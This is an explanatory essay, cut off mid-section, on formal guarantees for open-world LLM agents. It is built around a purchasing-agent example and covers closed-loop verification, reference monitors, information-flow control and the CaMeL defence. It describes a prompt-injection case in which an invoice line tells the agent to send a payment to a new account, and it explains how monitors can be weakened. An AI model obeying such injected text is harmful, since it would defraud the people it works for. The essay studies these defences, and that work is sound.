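# Do Guarantees for Open-World AI Agents Need a Verified Model of Their Environment?

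## What an open-world agent is and what a guarantee about it says

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task. Many current agents are built around a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text. Ordinary software turns parts of that text into actions, such as opening a web page, sending an email, running a script or making a payment. An open-world agent acts in surroundings that its builders do not control and cannot list in full, such as the web or an office.

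People who hand money or private records to such an agent may want a guarantee, meaning a claim that a stated property holds, always or with a stated probability, across a stated range of environments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check agents, makes the usual argument that agents in consequential domains need assurances beyond good benchmark scores. But the results of an agent's actions depend on how websites, programs and people respond to them. Some researchers conclude that a guarantee must rest on a mathematical model of those responses. Others doubt that anyone can build such a model of the internet or of human behaviour, and a third group tries to establish guarantees without one.

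### The agent, its environment and the loop between them

Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of an agent, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reproduces, is broad. It covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, including a thermostat. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) defines the boundary between agent and environment. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's environment therefore includes its own motors, and a software agent's environment includes the mail program it uses.

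The line between an agent and its environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, but much of what lies beyond that line can still be known. The environment can include both software whose code the builders can read and a stranger who opens an email. The builders can know far more about the software than about the stranger, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to give a guarantee.

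An agent and its environment together form what engineers call a closed loop. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and that state produces the next observation. For an agent that operates a computer, the observations might be screenshots or the underlying structure of a web page, which carry only partial information about the state, as ICLR Blogposts' *Key Definitions* (2026) points out.

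*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) sorts environments by whether the agent can get complete and accurate information about them, whether each action has a single guaranteed effect, and whether only the agent's actions change them. All three conditions hold for a program that solves a Rubik's cube, but none holds for an agent on the web, and nobody can list everything that might happen there next. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, made this point about a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to define all the variables that a model would need.

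### A purchasing agent and four claims about it

Take a small company that hands its purchasing to an agent. The agent reads suppliers' websites, exchanges emails with suppliers and with the company's own staff, runs scripts on a company computer to compare prices, and pays invoices from a company account. Its environment includes the websites, the computer that runs the scripts, the bank, the people who answer its emails, and anyone else who learns its address and decides to write. The owner would like to be able to make four claims:

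- (a) The agent never pays more than £500 a day without approval.
- (b) The agent never sends customer records outside the company.
- (c) Fraud costs the company no more than a stated sum.
- (d) The agent misleads no supplier to that supplier's harm.

The first two are action claims. They concern only what the agent does at its interface, namely which payment orders it issues and which messages it sends. The last two are outcome claims, about what happens in the world as a result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, between input-output and input-outcome relations, and hold that one can verify only input-output relations without a model of the world. Claim (d) shows why, since a supplier's loss does not appear in the agent's output.

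### Why a proof about one output does not cover a run

Suppose somebody proves that the language model never issues a payment order above £500, whatever text it reads. Claim (a) could still fail, because three payments of £200 come to £600.

Researchers call a result of this kind open-loop. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines open-loop verification as proving properties of a given network's inputs and outputs, and closed-loop verification as proving properties of the network together with the system it steers, which researchers usually describe by differential equations. Closed-loop verification is often harder, partly because small actions add up and partly because the environment supplies the inputs during a run, partly in response to what the agent did earlier. For example, when the purchasing agent asks a supplier for a discount, the supplier's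 answer becomes part of the agent's next input. A theorem about how the model treats one input therefore does not establish which inputs will arrive by the fortieth step, or what forty actions add up to.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification program of the same name, proved several properties of these networks. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, which the paper proved for all 42 networks it checked.

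Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested in closed loop whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice stays clear of an intruder. They combined the networks with equations of motion and made assumptions that favored the system, namely perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Their method works backwards from near-collisions, one second at a time, to check whether any permitted starting position leads to one. It usually found such a position in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system advised a turn that took it back in.

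Closed-loop proofs exist for small systems. The test problems in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include an adaptive cruise control whose network has five layers of 20 units, and another system in which a network with three hidden layers of 100 units controls four variables for 20 steps. Both systems have known equations for the next state. An agent that emails a supplier has no such equation for the reply, and the language model that reads the reply is many orders of magnitude larger than these networks.

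### The general form of a guarantee

Specialists in formal verification, the mathematical proof of properties of hardware and software, have a notation that keeps the environment in view. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the task as E, M ⊨ P: in environment E, system M satisfies property P. The description of E is there to make the assumptions about the surroundings explicit. For an agent that behaves partly at random, in surroundings that nobody knows exactly, a fuller form is useful:

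> For every environment E in S: Pr[the agent, running with E, violates φ] ≤ δ

E is one possible environment, a rule that specifies what can happen next, and with what probability, after any history of actions and observations. For example, the suppliers might be honest and slow in one E, while in another one of them forges invoices. S is the set of all environments that the guarantee covers. φ (phi) is the specification, a precise statement of what must or must not happen during a run. For claim (a), it would be "on no day do payments without approval add up to more than £500". Pr is the probability of a violation, accounting for chance in both the agent and E, and δ (delta) is the highest such probability that the guarantee allows, which is zero for a claim that something never happens.

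Because the guarantee is stated "for every" environment in S, its bound has to hold in the worst one. A result about typical suppliers would be weaker. The guarantee also has to state the length of the run, because small risks compound. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gives the simplest calculation for conversations with a language model: if each turn is safe with probability at least p in the worst case, all k turns are safe with probability at least p^k. Suppose the purchasing agent takes 200 steps a day, each safe with probability at least 0.999. The bound is 0.999^200, or about 0.82, for one day and below 0.02 for twenty working days. The agent may do far better, since p^k is only a lower bound, but this calculation cannot guarantee a higher figure.

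With the claim in this form, whether the guarantee needs a model depends on S, because the choice of S contains all of the guarantee's assumptions about the world. If S contains every possible environment, the claim holds in all of them and no model is needed. The guarantee rests on a complete model if S contains a single environment, described down to the probability of each reply to each email. Between those extremes, we have to ask how small S must be for the claim to be provable, and how we can know that the real environment is in it. If the real environment is outside S, the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing about how the agent will behave there.

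Claim (c) shows why S sometimes has to be restricted. Suppose every supplier in an environment is a fraud with a flawless website and paperwork. Any agent that buys anything there loses everything it pays, so no proof can cover that environment unless the stated sum is as large as the agent's whole budget. The owner might therefore restrict S to environments where at most one new supplier in a hundred is a fraud, and a proof may then be possible. But that limit is an assumption about the market, and it can't be proved by analyzing the agent.

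Bak and Tran's aircraft example shows the same trade-off. They found near-collisions when they considered the full range of speeds for the aircraft carrying the system, 100 to 1,200 feet per second. When they restricted that speed to between 1,000 and 1,200, they proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs was safe, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found near-collisions again. Narrowing S made the proof possible, but the guarantee doesn't apply below 1,000 feet per second.

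### Verifying, validating and testing

Verifying means proving mathematically that a formal object has a formal property, while validating means testing by observation whether a model fits the part of the world it describes. Proving that the inequality holds for every E in S is verification. Finding out whether the company's actual suppliers, mail servers and bank behave like some member of S is validation, and a proof cannot establish this because it starts from the description of S. The phrase "a verified model of the environment" is therefore slightly loose. If the environment is a program, one can prove that a model matches its code, but one can only check a model of a person or a market by comparing it with what people and markets do.

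Wing acknowledges that a proof of E, M ⊨ P has to assume that the descriptions of E and P are correct. For the parallel problem of trusting assumptions about unseen data, she suggests checking them by other means, such as statistical tools, or starting from a description simple enough to check by inspection.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) worked on a case study of highway driving in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They built a formal model of a single lane with cars ahead or behind and proved that a car under neural-network control avoids collisions for a trip of any length. They also found that the case study's written specification was inconsistent with the simulator supplied with it. A proof from the specification would therefore not have applied to the simulator as it stood, and the simulator only approximates a real road.

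Testing checks the agent in a finite number of situations, whereas a proof covers every situation in S, including those nobody thought to test. Bak and Tran examined how often simulation finds unsafe paths in a collision-avoidance system known to have them. Earlier evaluations of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so they ran 100 batches of that size for each of two kinds of encounter. A batch found 17 unsafe paths on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the aircraft were closing vertically, which means that at least 93 of the 100 vertical batches found none.

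Developers can test an agent in its real environment without having to describe that environment, but they still have to assume that conditions will stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions, but those conditions change when human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The purchasing agent faces the same risk from any fraudster who studies how it behaves.

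### Who disagrees

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and they think that strong assurances about capable systems require an explicit model of the world. They answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model by saying that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, since someone must now convince him that the model matches the real world closely enough. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs that a drone cannot crash, or that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make smallpox, would be worth a great deal of money, yet neither kind of machine comes with one today. Some security engineers avoid this dispute. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*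 (2026) aims to separate the guarantee from the neural network altogether and to block the agent's actions with an external barrier that can itself be formally verified. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes a module that formally checks an agent's policies and actions against safety specifications fixed in advance. This work is promising for the company's owner on claim (a) and perhaps claim (b), but claims (c) and (d) depend on what suppliers and fraudsters do after the agent's messages and payments have passed the barrier.

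## Stating the claim and finding what it assumes about the environment

Anyone who has to give or judge a guarantee starts from a claim in ordinary English, such as "the agent never sends customer records outside the company", and has to find out how much of it depends on things other than the agent. A three-step procedure finds most of these dependencies. The first step is to write the claim out in full. The second is to underline each term that refers to something outside the agent's interface, which consists of the inputs the agent receives and the actions it issues. The third is to ask whether some possible environment could make the claim false whatever the agent did. If so, work on the agent alone cannot establish the claim, and the guarantee needs an assumption that rules that environment out.

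The procedure borrows from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. One of the field's central distinctions, between requirements and specifications, comes from Michael Jackson, whose work van Lamsweerde reviews in *From Worlds to Machines*. A requirement is a statement about the world that a machine should help to satisfy, usually together with people and other devices. A specification is a statement about the events that the machine and the world share, and the machine must satisfy it alone. In van Lamsweerde's example of an automatic handbrake, the requirement is that the brake comes off when the engine speeds up, and the specification is that the controller sets one variable to "off" whenever another is "up".

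We need facts about cars, such as whether the sensor reads correctly, to show that meeting the specification achieves the requirement. Facts about cars can also show that the requirement was a bad one. For example, engine speed rises when the air conditioning starts, so a controller that met its specification could release the brake of a stationary car. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, holds that requirements are only about the environment.

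### Sorting the four claims

In claim (a), that the purchasing agent never pays more than £500 a day without approval, the terms to underline are "pays", "day" and "approval". If "pays" means that money leaves the company's account in the agent's name, a mistaken debit by the bank can make the claim false even if the agent never issues an order. The owner can avoid this by claiming instead that the payment orders the agent issues without an approval code total no more than £500 between one midnight and the next on the agent's clock. The agent can keep this version true in any environment, because it controls which orders it issues.

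The rewriting produces a list of assumptions that connect the new version to the old one: the bank carries out each order once, the clock is right, and only managers can produce approval codes. Van Lamsweerde would call the assumption about the bank a domain hypothesis, since it describes how part of the world behaves. The assumption about managers is closer to what he calls an expectation, because it prescribes how people should behave and the software cannot enforce it. The company may have to write a procedure telling managers not to share their codes.

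Claim (b) passes the test because an agent that sends nothing satisfies it in every environment, but "customer records" and "outside the company" still need definitions that a computer can apply. The owner might decide that the agent must send no text matching an entry in the customer database to any address not on a fixed list. The remaining assumptions are that the addresses on the list belong to staff and that no colleague's mailbox forwards to a private account.

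The word "sends" also needs a careful definition. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and that a formal rule against sending covers only the ways its author has identified. The purchasing agent runs scripts, and a script can leak a customer's name by requesting a web page with the name in its address.

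Claim (c), that fraud costs the company no more than a stated sum, fails the test because a thief who steals the company's bank password can make it false even while the agent is switched off. The owner could narrow the claim to fraud by suppliers whom the agent pays. An agent that buys nothing would then satisfy the claim in every environment, but the owner would have no reason to run it.

Claim (d), that the agent misleads no supplier to that supplier's harm, depends on what suppliers believe and what they lose. A supplier who takes the agent's silence for consent and starts making the goods can lose money without receiving a single message. The nearest action claim might be that the agent never writes anything that the company's own records contradict. But a supplier can draw a false conclusion from a true sentence, so deriving claim (d) from that action claim would require many assumptions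 about how suppliers interpret the agent's messages and its silence.

Passing the test shows only that for each environment, some agent would keep the claim true. Different environments may require different agents, and the company can deploy only one. This problem needs a separate argument, which comes after a second way of classifying claims.

### Safety, liveness and what a monitor can enforce

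Computer scientists also sort claims by when a violation becomes certain. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property holds if some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property holds if some good thing eventually happens. The formal definitions turn on whether a partial run can still be saved:

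P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation satisfies P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P.

Claim (a) is a safety property, because once the agent has issued unapproved orders for £501 in a day, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is a liveness property, because an agent that hasn't paid an invoice by a given date could still pay it later. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The company would want both kinds from its agent, since an agent that is switched off satisfies claim (a) but pays no invoices.

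Schneider used this distinction to work out what a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a rule. He shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. In one of his examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything except serving that customer, but it cannot make the provider serve, because the provider can just stop doing anything. A monitor on the purchasing agent is even less able to guarantee a delivery, which depends on a supplier the monitor doesn't control.

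A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the company requires the agent to pay each valid invoice within 30 days. The deadline makes this a safety property, because a violation is final once day 30 ends. But time keeps passing after the monitor halts the agent, so the monitor can't prevent the violation. Schneider gives the same analysis of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the limit is set in the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it. He also assumes that the monitor has enough memory, that it receives every relevant step, and that the program cannot tamper with it. For claim (a), the monitor only needs to store a running total for the day, and the designs that secure the other conditions are part of the study of action claims.

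Action claims and outcome claims can each be safety or liveness properties. Claim (c), an outcome claim, is a safety property because any violation occurs at a specific moment, when the losses from fraud pass the stated sum. A monitor that tracks only the agent's actions doesn't detect that moment, and by the time anyone discovers a fraud, the payment that made it possible may be weeks old.

One way around this follows from Schneider's observation that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any rule that the stricter one implies. If the agent's payments never total more than the stated sum, suppliers cannot defraud the company of more than that sum through those payments. The owner has then replaced a claim about outcomes with a claim about the agent's actions and a modest assumption about the bank. The drawback is that the agent can make no further purchases, even honest ones,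 once it reaches the limit.

Claim (b) can also be read strictly, to mean that outsiders must learn nothing about customers from the agent's behavior. No such monitor can enforce this exactly. Whether an order for forty wheelchair ramps reveals something about customers depends on what the agent would have ordered if the records had been different, and no single run contains that information. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent this kind of leak enforce a stricter rule, such as one forbidding the program to send any message after it has read a file. A purchasing agent could hardly do its job under that rule.

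### Two environments that look the same

Suppose the compressor in the company's cold store fails on a Friday night. An email arrives from the address of a supplier the company has used before, offering a replacement for £400 if the agent pays into a new bank account within the hour. The payment is below the £500 limit, so claim (a) does not rule it out. The owner wants a guarantee that the company will lose neither the £400 nor the contents of the cold store.

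In the first environment, a fraudster wrote the email, and a manager has already called an engineer who will repair the compressor whether or not the agent pays. Paying loses £400 and refusing loses nothing. In the second, the supplier wrote the email and no engineer is coming, so paying saves the contents and refusing ruins them. Up to the moment of choice, the agent observes the same things in both environments.

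Let p be the probability that the agent pays. p is the same in both environments because the agent's choice can depend only on what it has observed. The agent therefore fails with probability p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. The larger of these is at least one half, and it equals one half only when p is one half. If the set S of environments that the guarantee covers includes both, nobody can prove a failure bound δ below one half for any agent. A more intelligent agent has the same problem, because its observations don't show which environment it is in.

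The owner's claim passes the sorting test because an agent could satisfy it in either environment, but no agent can satisfy it in both. If there are k possible actions and k environments that look alike, with a different action the only safe one in each, then any agent fails with probability at least 1 − 1/k in some environment, and this bound rises with k.

The agent could gather evidence before choosing, for example by telephoning the supplier on a number from an old invoice. If it then pays with probability p₁ in the fraudulent environment and p₂ in the genuine one, its failure probabilities are p₁ and 1 − p₂. These add up to 1 − (p₂ − p₁), so the larger one is at least half of that sum. If the telephone check is right 95% of the time in each environment, p₂ − p₁ can be at most 0.9, and the lower bound falls from 50% to 5%. But the 95% depends on how often fraudsters manage to redirect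 telephone calls, which is an assumption about the environment. An owner who accepts an average over environments because perhaps only one such email in a hundred is fraudulent is also making an assumption about the environment, even if that figure may be right.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a closely related problem that they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent without further information cannot tell which is which. They use this problem to explain why theorems about learning in such settings always include restrictive assumptions.

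### What a safe fallback assumes

One objection is that a sensible agent would ask the owner instead of choosing between paying and refusing. If asking is harmless in both environments, an agent that always asks has a failure probability of zero, and the argument above no longer applies. A safe fallback is an action that causes no harm whenever the agent takes it. Most practical designs have one, such as stopping, waiting or handing over to a person.

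But whether asking is harmless depends on the environment. If the genuine environment is altered so that the owner is asleep and the supplier sells the part to someone else after an hour, asking ruins the contents of the cold store just as refusing does. The agent still fails with probability p in the fraudulent environment, and it now fails with probability 1 − p in the altered one, however it divides the remaining probability between refusing and asking, so the bound of one half applies again.

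"The fallback is safe" is therefore also an assumption about the environment, though often one of the easiest to justify. The owner of a cold store can make this assumption true by appointing somebody to answer the telephone at night or by installing a second compressor. Either is easier than predicting who will write to the agent.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that asks about everything is safe under this assumption but not very useful. Ideally, it would learn from experience and ask less. The usual theory of learning from rewards is a poor guide here because it mostly assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) do not assume this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment whose probabilities a computer could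 calculate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could still obtain.

Their theorem covers the stronger of these two kinds of agent, in an environment where near-maximal reward cannot be sustained forever. Any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before reaching that point.

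An untried course of action might always be better than the familiar ones, so an agent that is optimal in every environment has to keep trying everything. If it keeps trying things that have some fixed chance of destroying it, one of them eventually will. The definition of optimality doesn't penalize this, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal.

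The theorem shows that when S is very large, a learner cannot be guaranteed both to do well eventually in every computable environment and to avoid traps. It doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't try to be optimal in every environment. Much of the field avoids the conflict between these two guarantees by assuming that every state can be reached from every other. That assumption fails for a purchasing agent that has transferred all the money in the company's account to a fraudster, because the agent cannot return to the earlier state.

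Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the total risk an agent runs while it is learning. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input, then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to go to zero as T grows and the agent to ask in a shrinking fraction of steps.

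To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent must apply them to new inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that if the agent takes the mentor's action for a similar input x′ instead of the right action for x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks in a shrinking fraction of steps, its worst-case regret goes to 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and lets the safe action in each be independent of the others. Local generalization makes any one mistake in a small section unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the agent makes a great many of them. With L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions,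 at least 9,000 sections go without an answer, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of them. The average mistake has only a 0.000025 probability of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows some policy from a class known in advance and simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes. This means that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has finite VC dimension and no adversary can concentrate the inputs too narrowly. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It picks a policy according to these weights, but asks for help if it has not seen the mentor choose the recommended action on a nearby input. The regret and the fraction of steps on which it asks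 for help then both go to zero.

The fraction of steps on which the algorithm asks a question may fall slowly as the number of steps, T, grows. If n numbers describe an input, the main factor in the bound on this fraction is T to the power −1/(4n+2). With n = 10 and a million steps, that factor is still about 0.72. This is an upper limit that ignores constants, so the algorithm might ask much less often. However, describing an email would usually take many more than ten numbers, which would bring the factor closer to 1. The follow-up paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in environments where mistakes may be permanent, and its exponent also worsens as n grows.

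The theory shows that an agent can become mostly self-sufficient without a model that predicts its environment, but it still needs assumptions about that environment. The mentor must be nearly always right and must answer before it is too late to act, but in the cold store example the owner was asleep. Local generalization must also hold even where some people may be trying to break it. A forged invoice can differ from a genuine one by a single digit in the account number and still require the opposite action. Plaut and colleagues assume only that some numerical description of the inputs exists in which similar cases call for similar actions. But the algorithm must measure distances in that description, and for forged invoices a good measure of distance would amount to a good detector of forgeries.

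### The argument from undecidability

A more sweeping argument against guarantees comes from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, preprint 2016, journal version 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to harm. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. The new program is harmful if and only if T eventually stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no program can do in general.

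The proof is sound, but a company deploying an agent doesn't need to classify every possible program. It can refuse any program that comes without a proof. Schneider describes an existing technique, proof-carrying code, in which a computer checks a program's accompanying proof before running the program. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even though no general method can decide which programs have the property. The company will turn away some harmless programs because nobody has found a proof for them, which reduces usefulness but not safety.

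*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same reply in more detail. Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always produces acceptable outputs, but developers can still build an unlimited number of acceptable systems from parts and operations with proven properties. They also describe a filter for any model that always finishes its computation. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed output that the judge is known to accept. Running the model repeatedly as an agent can bring the problem back, because the agent may never stop and the judge has checked only single outputs, not the whole run. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

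Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to verification and answered that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Their point about languages is weak, because people do prove things about particular programs written in general-purpose languages. Having the state of the world as input is a serious problem, but it has little to do with undecidability. The theorem assumes we know which operation harms people, so it leaves open how anyone would recognize a harmful payment or email. Melo and colleagues likewise say the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge.

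For claim (a), defining the judge is easy. It adds up payment orders, and it works even if nobody could ever analyze the program behind it. In the cold store, by contrast, the owner could have a complete and correct proof of how the agent responds to every possible email, and the agent would still fail at least half the time in one of the two environments. The argument for that failure rate assumes nothing about how much anyone knows of the agent's code.

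## Guarantees that hold however the environment behaves

A company can prove claim (a), the £500 daily limit, without knowing anything about its suppliers or the language model inside its purchasing agent, but only if the agent cannot act directly. The agent may only propose actions, and a small separate program, which security engineers call a reference monitor, carries out or refuses each one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) credits this idea to Anderson (1972). It credits Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) with the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected object to pass through the check.

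### The spending counter

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the monitor's work as a cycle. The monitor intercepts a proposed action and computes the state that would follow. It then either blocks the action and discards that state, or executes the action and stores the new state. For claim (a), the state consists of a date and a number c, which counts the pounds spent without approval on that date. When the agent proposes an order for x pounds without an approval code, the monitor does the following:

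1. It refuses the order unless x is a positive amount in pounds.
2. It reads the clock. If the date is later than the stored one, it stores the new date and sets c to 0.
3. It refuses the order if c + x is more than 500.
4. Otherwise, it stores c + x as the new value of c, and then sends the order to the bank.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The invariant is that the unapproved orders sent on the stored date total at most c, and that c is at most 500. At the start, both the total and c are zero. A refusal changes neither, and a new date resets both to zero. When the monitor sends an order, the total and c both rise by x, so the total is still at most c, and step 3 ensures that the new c is at most 500. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of proposals.

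The induction fails if the programmer gets these details wrong. Without step 1, an order for minus £400 would make room for another £400 of spending. If the monitor handled two orders at once, it could check two payments of £300 while c was still zero and let both through. If it sent the order before storing the new total, a crash between the two steps would leave a payment uncounted. When the monitor stores the total first, as above, a crash can only leave c too high, which reduces what the agent can spend but doesn't break the limit. *Agenra* (2026) uses this safer sequence in a monitor whose core is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. The core deducts from the agent's quota and uses up any approval before a tool runs, so an agent can't reuse an old approval.

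Forged invoices, hacked websites and persuasive emails can affect this guarantee only by changing which orders the agent proposes, and the proof covers every possible sequence of proposals. The failure probability δ is therefore zero however long the agent runs. The proof would still hold if the company replaced the language model with one designed to overspend.

### Rules for other actions

A company will usually want rules about more than payments. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for writing them. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and an enforcement step. For example, a rule can require the user's confirmation when an agent makes a financial transaction above a threshold. For claim (a), the condition would have to use the running total rather than the size of a single payment.

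*Progent* (2025) checks each of an agent's tool calls against general policies and policies specific to the user's request. It can also ask a language model whether the result of a tool call requires updating the restrictions. This is useful when nobody can predict what a task will require. But if an update can loosen a restriction, the guarantee depends on a language model that may have just read an attacker's text. A cautious owner would let the language model tighten the restrictions but not loosen them.

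A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide immediately, often without knowing where a request came from or what the user intended. *Kairos* (2026) argues that such a monitor will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. It describes holding an action back and releasing it later, which lets a monitor enforce strictly more properties. The company could hold all payments until a manager has looked at them in the afternoon, but this would not help when a supplier wants the money within the hour.

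### Labels on data

Claim (b), that the agent never sends customer records outside the company, is harder to enforce with simple rules. A monitor could search outgoing messages for names in the customer database, but it would miss a record that the language model had translated or summarized. Information-flow control avoids this problem by tracking where data came from instead of what it looks like. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this.

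First, each tool attaches labels to the data it returns. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label shows whether the data came from a trusted source. A customer record might be labeled "staff only, trusted", and an email from a supplier "staff and that supplier, untrusted".

Second, the labels carry over to anything derived from the data. A result that depends on two pieces of data may go only to people who may read both, and it is untrusted if either piece is. Nobody can reliably determine which parts of its input a language model used, so its output gets the combined labels of all its input. If that input includes both the customer record and the supplier's email, the model's reply is untrusted and for staff only.

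Third, the system checks the labels before each action. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. An agent may send data through a channel only if every recipient is a permitted reader, and it may take a consequential action only if the request and its arguments come from trusted data. The first policy blocks the reply to the supplier, even if the model writes the customer's name in another alphabet. It also blocks a reply that says only "Tuesday is fine", because the label depends on what the model read rather than what it wrote.

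FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the model that plans the agent's actions. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the next step depends on the contents, the model can query a second language model that has no tools and limit the answer to a fixed format such as yes or no. With a yes-or-no answer, an attacker who controls the email controls only one bit of what the planning model reads.

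The guarantee such a system gives for claim (b) depends on how we define a leak. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which roughly means that if we fix the sequence of actions, changing the secret data would not change what outsiders receive. But the sequence may depend on the secrets, as when customer records lead the agent to order wheelchair ramps. Noninterference is a stronger property and matches the strict reading of claim (b). It means that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for practical use, because enforcing it would mean much the same ban on sending after reading that Schneider described.

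Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a form of noninterference for a small programming language in which agents can write and run their own code. The proof, checked in Lean, accounts for the randomness of language models, but the guarantee still allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes. A second theorem covers the case in which an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The drawback is that the language stops some harmless programs. For example, it halts a program that writes to a public conversation after a decision based on a secret, even if the message would have revealed nothing.

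### Prompt injection and CaMeL

Confidentiality checks limit what an attacker can extract from an agent, but an attacker may also want to control what the agent does. Prompt injection is text from outside that a language model treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's invoice might include a line telling the agent to send its next payment to a new account. Training can make a model less likely to follow such text, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't. A guarantee for every environment must hold even if an attacker writes every email the agent receives.

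*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defense from Google DeepMind. CaMeL divides the work between two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains. Suppose a manager writes, "Pay the invoice that Harris Ltd emailed yesterday." A privileged model receives this request, but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. An interpreter runs the program and calls a quarantined model for the extraction step. The quarantined model reads the email but cannot use tools, and the interpreter stores its output in a variable.

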